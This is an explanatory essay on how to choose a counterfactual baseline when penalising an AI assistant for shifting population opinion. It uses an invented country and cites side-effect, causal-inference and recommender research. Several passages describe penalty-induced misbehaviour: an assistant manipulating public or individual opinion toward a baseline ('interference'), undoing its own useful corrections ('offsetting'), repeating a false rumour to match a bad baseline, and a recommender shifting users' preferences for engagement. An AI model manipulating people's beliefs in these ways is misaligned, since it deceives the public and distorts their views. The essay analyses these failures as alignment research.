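# Counterfactual baselines for population opinion when AI assistant use is near-universal

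## Why a penalty on opinion change needs a counterfactual

A counterfactual baseline for population opinion is an estimate of the distribution of answers a whole population would give today to a fixed set of questions if an AI system had never come into use. Anyone who wants to hold an AI assistant (a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language) accountable for moving public opinion needs this estimate, because measuring how far the assistant moved opinion requires some idea of where opinion would otherwise have been.

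The main worry is scale. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that most chatbot users rely on a few chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude), and argue that an update to these models could shift a whole public's beliefs in one direction. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure such a shift. It does suggest why checking single answers for bias might not be enough, because a slant too faint to notice in one reply could add up over a hundred million replies.

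### The penalty

AI safety researchers have a general device for unwanted side effects. Training pushes a system towards a higher score, called the reward, and the designer subtracts from that score a charge for the changes the system makes to its surroundings. Applied to public opinion, the rule is:

reward = task reward − λ × d(P, B)

The task reward is the score for doing what users ask. P is population opinion as pollsters observe it, and B is the baseline opinion that the penalty compares it with. The distance function d turns the gap between P and B into a single number, and λ (lambda) is the weight the developer puts on each unit of that distance. If λ is zero, opinion has no effect on training. If λ is very high, the assistant's best policy is to avoid saying anything that might change someone's mind, which would make it nearly useless.

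Many distances would work, but every calculation below uses the simplest, the absolute difference in mean support on one yes-or-no question, in percentage points. This loses little information about that question, since the share in favour determines the whole distribution of answers. But it misses individual switches that cancel out, as well as changes on every other question. It also doesn't distinguish an assistant that talks people into a falsehood from one that talks them out of it.

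A developer can choose λ, choose d, score the tasks and pay a polling firm for P. No polling firm can supply B.

In an invented country, 44% of people supported a certain policy in 2022, and support had been rising by 0.5 points a year. That trend alone would bring support to 46% in 2026. Events unrelated to AI add another point, so support without assistants would be 47%. But everybody has taken up the same assistant. Using it raises a person's support by 2 points, and living among other people and sources that use it raises support by another 4. Pollsters in 2026 therefore find 53% support, of which 6 points are due to the assistant.

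If the developer somehow knew that B was 47%, d would be 6. With a task reward of 10 and λ at 0.5, the assistant's reward would be 10 − 3 = 7. Suppose the developer instead uses the last poll from before assistants spread, which was 44% in 2022. Now d is 9 and the reward drops to 5.5. The assistant is penalised for all nine points, though three of them would have happened anyway. This gives it a reason to hold back social change that it did not cause, which AI safety researchers call interference behaviour. A baseline that is too high leaves some of the assistant's real influence unpenalised. With B at 51%, the penalty covers only 2 of the 6 points.

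### Potential outcomes when other people's use matters

Statisticians usually represent what would have happened by giving each person a set of potential outcomes, one for each condition the person might have been in. They define a causal effect as a difference between two of these outcomes. In a drug trial on a disease that does not spread, two potential outcomes per patient are enough, the patient's health with the drug and without it. Only one of the two occurs, so researchers compare groups of patients.

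A person's opinion of a policy depends on what the neighbours think as well as on the person's own use of an assistant, so two potential outcomes per person are not enough. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) starts from the most general case, in which one person's outcome may depend on who else in the population gets the treatment. The table of potential outcomes then needs a column for every possible pattern of use. A village of three people has eight patterns and therefore 24 potential opinions, of which we observe three. With n people the table has 2 to the power n columns, and we still observe only one.

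Nobody can learn anything from such a table without assumptions, and Karwa and colleagues separate three kinds. One is about who can affect whom. If only a person's ten contacts matter, that person has 2,048 potential opinions left, whatever the size of the country. Another is about how the contacts' use adds up. If only the share of contacts who use the assistant matters, the 2,048 shrink to 22. The last is about the shape of the response. If the person's own use adds a fixed amount and the contacts' use adds an amount proportional to its share, with no interplay between the two, then three numbers are enough. The invented country makes all three assumptions. Write z = 1 for a person who uses the assistant and z = 0 for one who does not, and write e for the share of that person's contacts and sources that use it, from 0 to 1. Average support among people in that position is then:

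support = 47 + 2z + 4e

A single person either supports the policy or does not, so the figure is best read as the percentage in favour among many people in the same situation. Four situations will come up repeatedly.

| Situation in 2026 | z | e | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the assistant | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| A lone user among non-users | 1 | 0 | 49% |
| A lone non-user among users | 0 | 1 | 51% |
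| Everybody uses the assistant | 1 | 1 | 53% |

The direct effect is the change in a person's opinion caused by their own use while everyone else's use stays the same. Here it is 2 points, whether calculated from the first two rows or the last two. Spillover is the change caused by other people's use, here 4 points at most. (Statisticians usually call this interference, but that word is easily confused with the behaviour described above.) The total effect is opinion when everyone has the system minus opinion when nobody has it, or 53 − 47 = 6 points.

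The world in which nobody has the system is the natural reference point in this literature too. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) measures effects against a benchmark in which no one is treated, because with spillover it is generally not possible to compare against a world in which only one person goes untreated. For opinion, that benchmark is the 47% in the top row.

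The 2-point direct effect and the 4-point spillover add up to the total only if the effect of a person's own use doesn't depend on other people's use. Suppose that people who use the assistant have already heard its arguments, so hearing them again from friends moves them a point less. Support under universal use would then be 52%, and the total effect 5 points. Own use adds 2 points in a world of non-users, leaving 3 for spillover, but only 1 point in a world of users, leaving 4. Both splits are correct, and the same paper derives both. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the first, defining the direct effect in the absence of any exposure to other people's treatment. The choice hardly matters for a penalty, which depends on the total, but it matters a good deal to someone who has measured one part and hopes to infer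 the rest.

### What a comparison of users with non-users measures

The obvious way to measure an assistant's effect is to poll users and non-users and subtract one result from the other. This can only work while both groups exist, so suppose that half of the invented country uses the assistant and that the two halves mix freely. Half of everybody's contacts are then users. Users stand at 47 + 2 + 2 = 51%, where the first 2 points come from their own use and the second 2 from their contacts. Non-users get only the points from contacts, so they stand at 47 + 0 + 2 = 49%. The difference is 2 points.

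That is a good estimate of the direct effect, but it leaves out the spillover, which lifted both groups by the same amount and so cancels out of the comparison. Average support in the country is 50%, which is 3 points above the 47% it would otherwise have been, and the gap would rise to 6 points if the other half took up the assistant. A penalty at this stage should target the "overall effect". *Outcome-Adaptive Lasso with a Mixed-Effects Model under Partial Interference* (2026), restating a scheme that Hudgens and Halloran set out in 2008, defines this as the difference between a population's average outcomes under two allocation strategies, meaning two policies for who gets the treatment. Here the two policies are half uptake and next to none, and the overall effect is 3 points.

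In general, for any level of use, the gap between the groups is:

users − non-users = (difference they would have had anyway) + 2 + 4 × (users' e − non-users' e)

Each term can be wrong separately. In the last one, the two groups' exposure will differ somewhat because users tend to know other users. If 80% of users' contacts are users but only 20% of non-users' contacts are, the gap widens to 4.4 points. It reaches the full 6 when users know only users and non-users know only non-users. Randomizing whole communities instead of individuals is meant to create this separation. Without it, the comparison gives the total effect only if there is no spillover, so that the direct effect is the total effect, or if errors happen to cancel.

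The first term can be worse, since it can have any size and either sign. Suppose that without the assistant, 50% of the people who took it up would have supported the policy, and 44% of the others, which still averages to 47%. With free mixing, the gap in the poll is 8 points. If the two figures are reversed, the gap becomes minus 4 points, and an assistant that raises everyone's support appears to lower it.

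### How far use has spread by 2026

AI assistant use is universal in the invented country but not in real ones. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*). The share is higher among adults under 50, but still only 63%. About a quarter of all adults use a chatbot daily, and 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year before.

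Companies' own counts sound larger. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in September 2026, which, taken at face value, is about one person in seven worldwide. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains why that figure may exceed the number of people. In a 2025 study, researchers affiliated with the company counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so someone who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. It is unclear whether the company still counts this way. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. The two totals cannot be added together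 because many people use both.

An assistant can influence people's opinions even if they don't use it. They may read AI-written text they didn't ask for, at the top of a search page or in a news article, or hear the assistant's argument from a relative. In the formula above, z is direct use, such as asking the assistant a question, and e includes these indirect routes.

Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results, while 30% do not and 10% are not sure. Among those aged 18 to 29, 72% read them, and adults 65 and over are the least likely to. More adults therefore read AI search summaries than use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user read the summaries, 11% of adults would be reading them without using a chatbot. That is more than a fifth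 of all non-users, and the true share must be higher if some chatbot users skip the summaries, as some surely do.

Exposure through AI-written news and through conversation with chatbot users is harder to count. Pew's report gives no figure for either, and a survey could not reliably measure exposure to AI-written news, because people often cannot tell which articles AI helped write. If half of adults use chatbots, five friends picked at random would have about a 3% chance of all being non-users. People don't pick friends at random, and the chance is higher for a retired person whose friends are also retired. Even so, probably few Americans have no contact at all with a chatbot user.

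### Why the remaining non-users are a poor control group

A control group is a set of people whose outcomes stand in for what would have happened without the treatment. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, but they are a problematic control group because no one assigned them to be non-users. Among non-users in the Pew survey, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy. Such attitudes tend to correlate with others. A person who distrusts a chatbot's accuracy may also distrust government statistics or large companies, and that distrust could affect their view of a new policy regardless of any chatbot.

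Chatbot users and non-users also differ by age, income and race. Only 23% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. Use rises from 41% among people with lower incomes to 66% among those with upper incomes. It is 70% among Asian Americans and 46% to 49% among White, Black and Hispanic Americans. On any question that divides old from young or poor from rich, users and non-users would disagree even if chatbots had no effect on opinion.

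The gap varies by question. In the Pew figures, chatbot use is almost identical among Republicans and Democrats, at 49% and 50% (both counts include people who lean towards the party), and nearly so among men and women. Selection may therefore matter less on an issue that splits the public mainly by party. It matters more on questions about AI itself, because adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are also the most pessimistic about the technology. Of that group, 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. A naive poll on AI regulation would mix that age difference with any effect chatbots have on their users' views.

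Researchers can correct for some of this by weighting the non-users to match users on age, income and party leaning, which brings the remaining difference closer to the direct effect. They cannot weight by traits that nobody recorded, and recording more traits now is not a safe fix because assistants may have changed those traits already. If assistants have lowered trust in the news media, for example, then matching users and non-users on that trust removes part of the effect the researcher wants to isolate. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects* notes that spillover makes this problem larger, since a trait measured after treatment may respond to other people's treatment as well as to one's own. Non-users' answers are therefore suspect too. The safe traits are those measured before assistants spread, for the same people, and few surveys followed the same people for that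 long.

Even if a survey matched non-users to users perfectly, the non-users would still live in the same country as the users, and their indirect exposure to the assistant would grow as use spread. The comparison therefore gets worse just when the effect on public opinion becomes large enough to worry about. In the invented country, where people mix freely and the two groups are otherwise alike, the gap between users and non-users is 2 points when half the population uses the assistant, and the assistant has raised average support by 3 points. At 80% use, support is 50.2% among non-users and 52.2% among users. The gap is still 2 points, but average support is 51.8%, which is 4.8 points higher than it would have been without the assistant.

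Real non-users at that stage would also be an unusual group. In the Pew survey, 40% of current non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot within a year. They make up about a fifth of American adults, and if everyone else started using chatbots, they would be the only non-users left for comparison.

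## Which world counts as the one without the system

Even a perfect control group has to represent a particular world, and someone must choose that world before estimating anything. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person must say what the influence is relative to. The paper's baseline is how the person would have changed in the system's absence. "Absence" could mean opinion before the system arrived, opinion today if it had never arrived, or opinion today if it had been switched off last month. In the invented country, these are 44%, 47% and nearly 53%. More data won't show which one a penalty should use, because each is the right answer to a different question.

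### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers first faced this choice with simulated robots. They wanted an agent (a program that takes actions to earn reward) to do its job without breaking things, and the penalty they used has the same form as the one on opinion. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write this penalty with the present state of the world, s, in place of P and a baseline state, b, in place of B.

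Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three definitions of b. In their setting, the agent takes one action per time step and can choose to do nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline in the last row below comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*.

| Baseline | State of the world it refers to | Translated to opinion | Invented country, 2026 |
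|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The last poll before assistants spread | 44% |
| Inaction | The world now, if the agent had done nothing since it began | Opinion now, if the assistant had never come into use | 47% |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now, if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Opinion now, if the assistant had fallen silent for the latest month | 52.9% |

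For opinion, the length of a step is a choice, and the table uses one month. It assumes that the assistant's 6-point effect built up evenly over the 48 months from 2022 to 2026, at an eighth of a point per month.

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes something was already in good order. Penalising distance from the starting state assumes that the world was in good shape at the start. The inaction baseline assumes only that the processes under way were good, and the stepwise version assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. A developer who sets B at 44% is therefore treating the public opinion of 2022 as correct.

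### The starting state and interference behaviour

The starting-state baseline does have a practical advantage, which is that pollsters actually measured it. The trouble is that opinion moves on its own, so an assistant that adds 6 points pays for 9, natural drift included. That is unfair to the developer, but the incentive it creates is worse. Compare three possible assistants, each with a task reward of 10 and with λ at 0.5:

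| True effect on support | Support in 2026 | Distance from 44% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus 6 points | 53% | 9 | 5.5 |
| None | 47% | 3 | 8.5 |
| Minus 3 points | 44% | 0 | 10 |

The assistant that pushes support back to 44% receives no penalty, although its true effect is to lower support by 3 points. Training would favour it over an assistant that had not influenced public opinion.

Krakovna and colleagues produced this interference behaviour in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the sushi on the way. The researchers tried two penalties based on how much the agent could still achieve afterwards. When they measured the change from the starting state, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because the dish could not be restored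 once eaten. When they measured it from either of the inaction baselines, the agent left the sushi on the belt. A cruder penalty, based on whether the agent could get back to the starting state, caused no interference, but only because that was impossible whatever the agent did.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for whether a penalty contains an incentive to interfere. The test removes the reward for the task and checks whether the agent could then score better than by following its default course, such as doing nothing. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the invented country, because an assistant that has no influence ends up 3 points from the baseline, while one that argues against the policy can reduce that distance to zero.

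The same thing can happen to a single user. In a toy case from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system judges everything by the preferences a man called Bob had at the start. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist then and later stopped being one, the system's best policy would be to turn him back into one.

### Never having existed, and never having acted

The inaction baseline goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine an AI that is switched on by a signal through a wire, where the wire passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI's objective is U = u − μR, where u is its score for the task, μ is a weight, and R measures the difference between the world where the signal gets through and the world where it is blocked.

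Later work usually replaces the baseline in which the AI was never switched on with one in which the agent is present but always does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ slightly, because an agent's presence can affect its surroundings. The difference hardly matters for a robot in a grid, but it could be large for an assistant that everybody has heard of. Newspapers might have cut staff and schools might have changed how they teach because the assistant exists, even if it had refused to discuss any political question. Measuring the system's whole effect therefore requires the baseline in which it never came into use, which is what 47% refers to here.

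This baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because an assistant that has no effect on support incurs no penalty, and no other behaviour can do better. Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2020 that their own penalty also creates no incentive to interfere when the environment contains no chance events.

The baseline should take as given any chance events that the assistant did not cause. In one of their examples, a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not step in on the unlucky occasions, and it should not break the vase on the others. Averaging over both gives the wrong baseline either way, so they want to compare the agent with what would have happened on that particular visit, though they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Similarly, in the invented country, one of the 3 points of drift came from events unrelated to AI.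 If those events had only a one-in-four chance of happening when seen from 2022, average support without assistants would be 46.25%, and comparing an assistant with that average would wrongly attribute three quarters of a point of change to it. The right reference is 47%, which includes the full effect of those events.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline has a different weakness, which researchers call offsetting. The agent undoes the results of its own work to get back to the baseline. In the grid world that Krakovna and colleagues built to demonstrate this, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. With several of the penalties they tried, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and put it back on the belt to break.

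This happens because the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the world differs from the baseline, and in the baseline world the vase is in pieces. The same applies to opinion. If an assistant shifts support by 1 point and the developer applies the penalty monthly, the shift adds a point to the penalty every month that it lasts. Over a year that is 12 points, and an assistant that reversed the shift after the first month would avoid 11 of them. Offsetting also depends on how the penalty measures distance from the baseline. In the experiments with this baseline, offsetting disappeared with penalties that counted only irreversible losses, but it appeared with every penalty that counted change in either direction, as the opinion penalty does.

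Suppose a false rumour that the policy will close hospitals is spreading in the invented country. When people ask the assistant about it, the assistant correctly tells them it is false. These corrections account for 1 of the 6 points by which the assistant raised support. The other 5 come from a slant in how it summarises the arguments. If the developer retrains the assistant against the 47% baseline, the training rewards it for dropping the slant, which in time brings support down to 48%. The training then equally rewards it for removing the last point, for example by raising objections to the policy in unrelated conversations. That would cancel the useful effect of correcting the rumour.

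Dropping the slant, though, was what anyone would want. Krakovna and colleagues defend this kind of offsetting in the 2020 paper with the example of an agent that has to go to the shop. It opens the front door to leave, and if it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door, even though this offsets its own earlier action. They suggest that whether an effect should be offset depends on whether it is part of the task. Saving the vase on the belt was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting out. Correcting the rumour is like saving the vase on the belt, and the slant is like the open door.

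They propose keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact, so that the task reward protects the intended effects. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid shutdown. They add that many tasks have no clear point of completion. This last objection applies to an assistant, which never finishes answering questions. Its developer would have to list in advance which of millions of changes of mind were the proper result of a good answer.

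Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think that some short-term offsetting is desirable, but warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. By 2026, voters in the invented country may have elected a government because of the policy, and hospitals may have hired staff for it. An assistant that then tried to undo its 6-point shift would disturb public opinion a second time.

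### Stepwise inaction, and whether silence is safe

The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for each effect, when it arises, and then counts that effect as part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by offsetting it. In the invented country, the assistant is penalized for an eighth of a point each month, which adds up to the full 6 points over 48 months.

The payments add up only if every effect appears within the month. Suppose instead that the assistant changes users' opinions in the month they consult it, and that friends and newspapers pass the effect on a month later. If the assistant were silent in March, this would remove only the direct effect of its March answers. By the time the spillover arrives in April, it is part of April's baseline. The payments then cover the 2-point direct effect but not the 4 points of spillover. The standard solution is an inaction rollout,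 which compares two futures: one in which the agent acts now and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from now on. For opinion, this requires forecasting how an answer will spread.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo harm it has already caused. The agent in the doorway receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. An assistant that had misled people in March would likewise have received its penalty already, and would gain nothing by correcting them in April. A company that compares each new version of its assistant only with the previous one has much the same lack of incentive to correct earlier harm, though its steps are longer.

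Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, but Lindner and colleagues argue that it often isn't. An agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. A harmful default can also leave side effects unpenalized. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, the stepwise default is always a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

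Something similar could happen with an assistant that people depend on. The figure of 52.9% rests on the assumption that a month of silence removes a month of influence and does no other damage. But if everyone now checks rumours with the assistant, and the places they used to check have closed or lost their readers, the hospital rumour could spread uncorrected during a month of silence. Suppose support would then fall to 45%. An assistant that kept correcting the rumour would be 8 points from this baseline and would be penalised for all 8, while one that repeated the rumour until support fell to 45% would receive no penalty.

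The baseline in which the assistant never came into use avoids the worst of this, since people would have kept their old habits rather than come to rely on an assistant that does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues would reject the demand that a baseline be safe. They say that a baseline represents what happens by default, which may well be bad, and that a bad outcome the agent did not cause is not its side effect. This is surely right for measuring influence. In training, however, the penalty pulls the assistant towards the baseline whether it is good or bad, so a developer who uses one should check that it represents an outcome the public would want.

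### One product, one company or the whole industry

Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if their signal failed and the AI stayed off, people would probably try to turn it on again. They treat this as a technicality and refer to ways of making the AI disregard that possibility. With commercial assistants, it is a large part of the problem, because a user whose assistant disappears will open another one.

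Suppose that a second company in the invented country offers an assistant with the same lean, which hardly anyone uses at present. The government orders the popular assistant off the market and all its users move to the rival. Support stays at 53%. The effect of the withdrawn product, meaning opinion with it minus opinion without it, is therefore zero. The effect of assistants as a whole is still 6 points. Other assumptions about what the users do give other answers:

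| What users do after the withdrawal | Support | Effect of the product |
|---|---|---|
| All move to a rival with the same lean | 53% | 0 points |
| Half move to that rival and half give up assistants | 50% | 3 points |
| All give up assistants | 47% | 6 points |
| All move to a rival that lowers support by 2 points | 45% | 8 points |

In the last row, the product's effect is larger than the industry's because the product also kept people from using an assistant that leans the other way.

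All of these figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A regulator deciding whether to ban one product should use the product-level figure, because a ban that sends everyone to an identical rival would not change opinion. Someone measuring the effect of all assistants on public opinion should use the 6-point figure. The product-level baseline works badly for setting penalties. If two assistants with the same lean each had half the market, and each could absorb the other's users, both developers could truthfully show that removing their product would change nothing, and neither would pay. Penalizing each for the industry's full effect would count 12 points for a shift of 6. One way to divide the effect is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they might arrive. Whichever assistant arrives first adds 6 points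 and the other adds none, so each is responsible for 3.

A counterfactual can also remove a whole company, which is broader than one product but narrower than the industry. A firm that makes a chatbot may also run a search engine that puts AI summaries above its results, and may license its model to others. Removing only the chatbot would leave much of the indirect exposure in place. A counterfactual for the company has to remove all of its AI products, including the licensed models, and include some account of which competitors fill the gap.

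### Natural change under a random recommender

Removing every assistant still leaves people with search engines and social media feeds, which have leanings of their own. Researchers who study those feeds have had to choose a replacement for the system they remove. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how a person's tastes would change without a recommender, the program that picks what appears in a feed. Ideally, they say, they would watch a user who could see all the available content and had full control over what to attend to. Since no such user exists, they approximate one with a random recommender, whose selections have the same mix as the whole pool of content. They call the resulting changes in taste natural preference shifts.

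In their model a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u, and so is each item of content, x. Engagement is the product u · x, which is high when the two point in the same direction. The distance between the shifts that a recommender causes and the natural ones is:

D = sum over time of the expected value of (x · u under the recommender − x · u under natural shifts)

Here x is whatever the user chose from the recommender's selection. A recommender has moved someone far if they now enjoy things they would not have enjoyed with their natural preferences, the ones they would otherwise have developed. The paper defines a second distance in the same way from the user's initial preferences, but calls these a very crude standard because people change their minds for ordinary reasons. Subtracting both distances from engagement is equivalent, after rescaling, to adding three scores for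 each item, which measure engagement under the user's present, initial and natural preferences. The experiments weight all three equally.

The test took place entirely in simulation. Preferences and content are points on a circle, and the simulated users start around 130 degrees. Two places attract them. Under the random recommender, they drift mostly towards the one near 80 degrees. At 270 degrees users choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to maximise long-run engagement moved them there. The penalised version kept them much closer to where they would have gone anyway. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories, and higher is better.

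| Engagement as judged by | Unpenalised | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained on that sum. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that sells advertising would notice it.

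Those scores depend on knowing exactly how the simulated users' preferences work, which nobody knows about real people. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with a neural network that had learned the users' behaviour from records of what they saw and chose. Systems trained on this model had true scores of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while the model's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. The estimates ranked the systems correctly but gave the harmful one more than twice its true score, and in practice a developer would have only the estimates.

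The method would be harder to apply to real users. Carroll and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee their results would carry over, that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that they deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. Their simulated users must choose something from every selection and cannot stop using the system. The method also needs a correct account of how people choose. Past recommenders have already shaped current users, so predicting forward from today misses some of the harm. The researchers therefore built a second model that estimates each user's initial preferences and predicts forward from those.

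It is not clear what a random policy would be for a conversational assistant. A recommender can pick items at random from a pool, but an assistant composes its replies, and one that strung words together at random would have no users, which amounts to having no assistant. A developer could have the assistant answer political questions with passages drawn at random from published articles, but the baseline would then reflect the balance of those articles, some of which AI systems had written by 2026. A more promising version keeps the facts fixed and randomizes the framing, so that one user gets the arguments in favour first and another gets the arguments against first. In the invented country, such an assistant would still correct the hospital rumour, and support would stand at 48%. Measured from there, the real assistant's effect is 5 points, which is the effect of its slant alone. This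 is a useful quantity, but it leaves out the effect of having an assistant at all.

### Opinion after good deliberation

There is no reason to think that natural change is always good. Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that an assistant required to preserve the natural course of people's preferences gives up on helping them think better than they would have alone. In most of their examples, a system required to keep preferences exactly on that course was permitted only to do nothing. Their more tolerant rule allows influence if every version of the person, influenced or not, rates the outcome at least as highly as the system's absence. On divisive matters, this rule may also permit no influence. The alternative is to specify which preferences count as correct, which requires taking a side.

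Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, try to avoid taking a side by using a procedure, the deliberative poll, as their reference. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method at Stanford. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the question in small groups and put questions to competing experts, and then poll them again. The paper proposes that an AI system's influence on people's views should resemble the influence of taking part in such a poll.

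The study used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including tax, climate, voting rules and chatbots. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans were each assigned one of 12 topics. They rated its proposals from 0 to 10, talked with an AI model, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Participants had a 75% chance of discussing their assigned topic, and the rest chatted about travel as a control group. The control mattered because half of the topics were about chatbots, and using one might change a person's view of them.

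Conversations about the topic lasted 10 minutes on average. About 44% of participants said that their views had changed, and individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of that movement must be noise, since people rarely give the same rating twice. The main result was that proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01) and absent among the people who talked about travel.

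The six models had nearly the same effect on people's views, although participants rated some of them as much more enjoyable than others. If the leading assistants push people in nearly the same direction, removing only one of them might change people's views very little, as in the thought experiment with the identical rival.

The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. The spread of individual opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. The researchers wonder whether the models were telling people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

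The benchmark is not meant as a training target, because its data are all American, its briefing material reflects somebody's choices, and polls go out of date, which is why it leaves out immigration. An assistant might also give people better information than a deliberative poll would, and it would be wrong to penalize it for that. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post about the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments, and that they have to assume another random sample would have changed its mind in a similar way. They want a steady supply of new polls, but as assistants spread, the citizens in those polls will arrive with views that assistants have already helped to form.

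Suppose that a deliberative poll in the invented country ends with 55% in favour. The causal baseline shows that the assistant moved the public by 6 points, from 47% to 53%, but not whether that was an improvement. By the deliberative standard it was, because the public is now 2 points from its considered view instead of 8. If the poll had ended at 40%, the same 6 points would be a move in the wrong direction. But the public would then be 7 points from the reference even if the assistant had no influence, and the assistant could avoid a penalty on that distance only by arguing the public down to 40%. This is interference behaviour again, although with a respectable target, and it is a good reason to take the researchers' warning about training seriously.

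The deliberative standard also cannot show what changed public opinion. If an election campaign had moved support from 47% to 53%, support would be just as far from the deliberative standard of 55%. DeliberationBench uses its travel group as a control to isolate the effect of one ten-minute conversation. Measuring the effect of several years of use by a whole population still requires an estimate of the baseline, which is 47% in this example.

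## Long-term holdout groups

One way to look for the missing 47% is to keep some people off the assistant from the day it launches and ask them what they think a few years later. A holdout group is a randomly chosen group of people whom a company keeps off a product, or off its updates, for a long time while everyone else has it. Companies already run holdouts for commercial reasons. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how a team at LinkedIn might keep 5% of users off a new feature for more than a month to learn whether the effect it measured at launch lasts. They complain that most of these holdouts run for a long time and end without anyone learning anything, and they advise starting one only with a clear question.

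### How a holdout works

Suppose that in 2022, before the launch, the developer in the invented country had drawn 1% of the population by lot and withheld the assistant from them. Because the draw was random, the held-out people would resemble everyone else in age and income, and also in traits that no survey records. This would remove the selection bias in comparisons with people who avoid chatbots by choice. Without the assistant, both groups would have reached 47% in 2026, within sampling error.

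The developer then has to refuse service to the held-out people for as long as the experiment runs. It polls both groups with the same questions before the launch and at intervals afterwards. The first poll confirms that the groups started out alike, and the later ones show when their opinions start to differ and whether the difference keeps growing.

At the end of the study, the analyst compares people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied. Statisticians call this an "intention-to-treat" analysis. Some held-out people will have used the assistant anyway, for example on a spouse's phone. Dropping them or counting them as users would bring back the bias that random assignment removed, because people who go to that trouble are not a random selection.

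### How many people it takes

Shifts in opinion are usually small, so a holdout needs many respondents. When a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, each person's answer has a variance of 0.25, so the average of n answers has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 0.5/√n. If the comparison group is very large, its sampling error is negligible, and the difference between the groups has about the same standard error.

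Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For this, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80%. With a difference of 1 point:

0.01 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (2.8 × 0.5/0.01)² = 19,600

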